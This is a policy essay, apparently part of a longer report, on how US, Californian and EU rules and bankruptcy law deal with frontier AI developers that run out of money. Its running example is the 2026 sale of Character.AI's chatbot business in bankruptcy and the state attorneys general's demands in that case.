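No government requires AI developers in general to get approval before each release, but several have some power over them. A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the most powerful models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly creates no licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic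 withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July.

Officials who have access to a model for thirty days may learn what it can do, but not whether its developer can pay next month's wages. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials ask about the developer's finances.

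The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, reaches further into companies' operations. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. An auditor could notice a shrinking safety team or a shortened test. But the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) can all raise money more easily than a typical start-up, and the companies most likely to run out of cash have not signed.

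California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. They must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must also publish and follow a safety framework, and explain any important change to it within 30 days. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation, but it cannot stop a release.

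The revenue test does not measure how dangerous a developer's work is or whether the developer is in financial distress. Safe Superintelligence raised $5 billion in one quarter, but it would be exempt from the stricter duties until it had large sales. If a failing developer's revenue dropped below $500 million, those duties would stop applying to it the following year.

The European Union's AI Act grants the strongest formal powers. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the company up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the hit in the worked example brought in $10 billion of revenue, a 3% fine would only lower the owners' average gain from rushing from $2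 billion to $1.94 billion, while an order to withdraw the model would lower it much more.

Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, they should also give their safety staff enough money, people and computing power. That gives the Commission a reason to ask about budgets, but a company with a well-funded safety team could be unable to pay it three months later.

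| | Can it stop a release? | Would it notice financial trouble? |
|---|---|---|
| US voluntary framework | Not formally, though the government has used export controls | Unknown |
| White House accord | No | Auditors might, at six large companies |
| California's SB 53 | No | Probably not |
| EU AI Act | Yes, by restricting or withdrawing a model | Perhaps, through questions about safety budgets |

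### Regulating the company instead of the model

SB 53 and the AI Act both single out models by the computing power used to train them. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that a law should instead cover any company that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing power. They estimated that five to ten American companies were building the most advanced systems.

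Their argument is based on how quickly the technology changes. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many larger ones in mathematics and coding because it spent longer working on each question. A law based on training compute would almost certainly have missed it. Regulators would also have to decide whether to count the computing power used for failed training runs or for creating training data. Companies could exploit those rules to keep a model just below the threshold.

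Regulating the company also covers activities that tests of a finished model do not. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention how a developer protects its secrets and whether it watches for employees who might sabotage its safety systems. They compare their approach to the regulation of banks and insurers, whose risky products also change quickly. A regulator that already supervises the whole company could also check how much cash it has.

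A law with a spending threshold can stop covering a company as it fails. Suppose the law covers developers that spend at least $1 billion a year. A developer that cut its annual spending from $1.2 billion to $700 million to survive would escape supervision just as its safeguards came under pressure. The law could prevent this by covering a company until it had sold, secured or deleted its powerful models. It would still not cover a company like Character.AI, which spent less than $10 million a month on computing and salaries in 2026.

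### Watching a company's cash

Since 1991, American law has required regulators to restrict a bank more tightly as its capital (the value of its assets minus its debts) shrinks, and usually to take it over within 90 days once the capital is nearly gone. The largest banks must also write plans, known as living wills, for closing safely.

An AI developer could have a similar duty to tell its regulator when it has less than a year of cash left. The start-up in the earlier example, with five months of cash and six months of testing to do, would have reported seven months sooner if its spending was steady. It could then have finished the tests with six months of cash left. OpenAI would not have to report yet. On the earlier estimate, it could end 2026 with about $77 billion, nearly twice the cash it expected to use in 2027.

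A company's cash balance can hide growing debts. Anthropic, for example, can give Broadcom notes in place of some rent, which preserves its cash but adds to its debts. The reporting duty should therefore also cover large payments falling due, missed payments and broken loan conditions. Reports would need to stay confidential where securities law allows, because customers and investors who saw them might leave and cause the failure the regulator was trying to manage.

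Many healthy start-ups have less than a year of cash between funding rounds, so a regulator that receives a report of low cash should ask questions before imposing restrictions. It could check whether the company had left security jobs vacant, shortened tests or loosened usage limits. Research on older industries suggests the damage would appear first in areas like these. If the company was also close to releasing a powerful model, the regulator could require it to get approval first, even if financially healthier companies did not need approval.

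That last step could discourage honest reporting, since a company might hide its position to keep its freedom. It would also miss a trailing company with plenty of cash, such as Uber in 2018 or xAI in 2025. Requiring every large developer to get approval would cover such companies, but it would slow down careful ones too.

A wind-down plan would settle in advance who guards the models after most of the staff have left, which buyers are acceptable, and when to delete a model that no acceptable buyer wants. The company would need to put money for the plan in a separate trust, as with money reserved for testing. For example, if secure storage and a small team cost $3 million a month, six months would cost $18 million. A promise to delete the weights would be hard to keep without a law supporting it, because creditors could ask the court to stop the company from destroying its most valuable property.

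### Who gets the models in a bankruptcy

A model's weights usually belong to the company that trained it, even if they are stored on a cloud provider's computers. When the company files for bankruptcy, the weights become part of the property available to pay creditors. A lender may have a claim on them as collateral. Other companies may have licences to use them, which US law often lets those companies keep. For example, conditions on a new owner of Character.AI's chatbot would not necessarily bind Google or Disney, which have their own licence deals.

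In Chapter 11, the company can sell its assets during the case if the judge approves. It normally picks an opening bidder, known as a stalking horse, whose offer sets a minimum price and who receives a fee if someone else wins. *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Disney offered $20 million, that its fee was $700,000, and that a rival had to bid at least $21.7 million. After the auction, the judge hears objections and decides whether to approve the sale.

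This process is designed to get a good price quickly, while the assets still have value. Character.AI held its auction 50 days after filing for bankruptcy. According to Giella, the judge approved the opening bidder for the chatbot business only after learning that Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, was behind the bidder. The company also named a reserve buyer, Immersive Holdings, in case the winning bidder does not complete the purchase.

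Bankruptcy judges reviewing a sale mainly ask whether the price and process were fair, though they can consider other factors. The government can block some foreign buyers on national security grounds, but nobody routinely checks whether an American buyer can run a powerful model safely.

A buyer of assets generally takes on only the obligations it agrees to. Character.AI's signed contract of 16 November included promises about users' consent, age checks and dealings with regulators, but Rijo found that only the seller made them and that they expired when the sale closed. The contract also required that the court's order impose no duties the buyer had not accepted. Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*, adds that the buyer would not have to honour users' requests to delete their data.

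A buyer could easily drop a safety framework that the developer had adopted voluntarily. The buyer would still have to obey the laws that apply to it, but some laws that covered the developer might not. SB 53's stricter duties depend on the previous year's revenue, including that of affiliates, so a newly formed buyer without large affiliates would not face them at first. A settlement or court order that expressly covered future owners would offer better protection, although a buyer might ask the bankruptcy judge to remove it.

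### When public safety comes before creditors

Bankruptcy freezes most lawsuits, but US law exempts governments enforcing health, safety and consumer protection rules. If Character.AI went bankrupt, Kentucky could therefore continue its case against the company and seek an order to change the product, while most private plaintiffs would have to wait. The exemption does not let a state collect a fine ahead of other creditors. Federal law also requires a company that keeps operating in bankruptcy to obey state law.

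In *Midlantic* (1986), the US Supreme Court limited a bankruptcy trustee's power to abandon property. Quanta Resources, a bankrupt company that processed waste oil, had left toxic waste at sites in New York and New Jersey. Its trustee abandoned the sites because they would cost more to clean up than they were worth, and stopped the security measures that had kept out intruders and prevented fires. The court ruled five to four that a trustee may not abandon property in breach of a state law reasonably designed to protect the public from identified hazards.

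A trustee who stopped paying to guard a dangerous model's weights would be doing something similar. But *Midlantic* would help only if a law already required the company to keep them secure. The court also said its rule did not cover speculative future dangers, so a state would have a much stronger case if tests had shown the model could help someone make a biological weapon. And the case concerned abandoning property, so it would not by itself stop a trustee from selling the model to a careless buyer.

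The Supreme Court of Canada went further in *Redwater* (2019). Redwater Energy, a small oil and gas company in Alberta, had some productive wells and many exhausted ones when it went bankrupt. Its trustee wanted to sell the good wells to repay a lender and abandon the others. The court ruled by five votes to two that the company's money had to go first towards making the old wells safe. The majority said the provincial regulator was enforcing a public duty, not collecting a debt as a creditor.

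*Redwater* shows how a regulator can use licences to make sure a bankrupt company's hazards are dealt with, though the ruling does not bind American courts. Alberta's oil companies needed licences for their wells, and the regulator could refuse to let a buyer take over the licences until someone dealt with the old wells. If developers needed a licence to hold very dangerous models, a regulator could likewise refuse an unsuitable buyer and make the bankrupt company pay for safe storage or deletion. Lenders would know about these costs in advance and have a reason to ask about them, as they did after the Apex Oil ruling on pollution.

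Paying to make a bankrupt company's models safe may leave less money for people the company has already harmed. In the bankruptcy example at the start, accident victims got $7.5 million of the $20 million left for unsecured creditors. If making the models safe took $10 million of that $20 million, the victims would get only $3.75 million. Money set aside under a wind-down plan would avoid this.

### The states' demands in the Character.AI case

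The first real test of these powers began on 14 October 2026, two days after Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. Forty attorneys general, from 39 states and the District of Columbia, told the court that any sale would have to address the company's safety and privacy problems. They warned that a buyer could reverse the company's limits on users under 18, which were voluntary, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *ATTORNEY GENERAL RAOUL SEEKS CONSUMER PROTECTIONS IN CHARACTER.AI BANKRUPTCY* (2026).

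The filing was a notice that reserved the states' right to object later. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes the conditions the states set out for a buyer, including better age checks, limits on children's open-ended chats, safeguards for users in crisis and the removal of characters that pose as doctors or therapists. The states also wanted users to be able to delete their data before a sale. They had tried and failed to agree on terms with the company before it went bankrupt. An agreement then would have given them firmer terms to enforce.

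*Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the standard contract Character.AI offered bidders in early November left out all nine of the states' conditions. The judge had indicated on 30 October that he would overrule the states' objections to the bidding rules. But the final rules dropped a clause that would have treated a creditor's silence as consent to the sale.

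The states had more success on privacy. At their urging, the court ordered the appointment of an independent ombudsman to review any sale involving user data, AI-related assets or the running of the platform, according to *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026). She advises the judge on privacy. American bankruptcy law provides for such an ombudsman in some sales of personal data, but has no equivalent for the sale of a model that might be dangerous.

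On 20 November, the states asked the court to keep sensitive data, and models trained on it, out of the sale. Jones notes that the states cited cases in which the Federal Trade Commission had made companies destroy models built with improperly obtained data, including one involving Kurbo, a weight-loss service that had collected information from children under 13. The deal announced on 2 December excluded the accounts of users under 18 but still included the company's AI models.

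| What the states wanted | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| An independent privacy review | The court ordered one |
| Changes to the bidding rules | The judge rejected most of their objections |
| Children's chats kept out of the sale | The company has excluded accounts registered to under-18s |
| Models trained on sensitive data kept out | The sale includes the company's models |
| Safety conditions for the buyer | The November contract had none, and the company says the buyer will keep its standards |

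Excluding children's accounts is a real gain, though the company has not said that the states' objections led to it. The exclusion depends on age records that the states considered unreliable, since children may have registered as adults. State regulators still opposed the sale on 3 December, and the judge could add conditions at the hearing due on 7 and 8 December. If the judge does, and the final contract still bars duties the buyer has not accepted, the buyer might withdraw.

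Privacy and consumer protection laws already covered the concerns that Character.AI's chatbots raised. But a state trying to stop the sale of a model that could help someone attack a power grid might have fewer laws to rely on and no record of past victims to show the judge.

### Letting a stronger rival buy the company

A regulator could also remove the motive to gamble by helping a failing developer find a buyer before it released anything. In the worked example, the owners expect $2 billion from rushing and the company owes $5 billion, so the owners would prefer a safe sale at any price above $7 billion. At a lower price, the lenders could give up part of what they were owed. If the company sold for $4 billion, the lenders could let the owners have $2.1 billion and keep $1.9 billion, which is more than the $1.75 billion they would expect from a rushed release.

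The rival might pay more than the company is worth alone because the purchase removes a competitor, and competition authorities might object for the same reason. American merger guidelines allow some otherwise unlawful purchases of failing companies, but the company generally has to show that it is likely to fail, has little hope of reorganising and has no less harmful buyer. A developer that waits until it can prove this may spend months with nothing to lose. Regulators could decide sooner if the developer reported its distress early and agreed not to release new models during the review.

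Fewer competitors could make the race safer, since the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model usually rises with the number of teams. But the effect depends on who buys the failing company. If the second-placed developer bought it and narrowed the leader's advantage from 0.3 to 0.2, the leader would cut safeguards to stay ahead. The chance of disaster would rise from 70% to 80% when every team knows the others' capabilities and enmity is at its maximum. If the leader bought the failing company instead, the gap could widen, but the leader would gain more power over prices and the technology, and a government would find it harder to let the leader fail later.

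If no buyer appears, the government could rescue the company. Wiping out the shareholders would keep them from counting on a rescue, but if the government waits until the company is insolvent, they will already have had their chance to gamble. Bank regulators try to act while a bank still has some capital left, so that its owners have something to lose. American AI regulators have no comparable power to take over a developer, and its owners would probably sue if the government tried to seize the company while it could still pay its debts.
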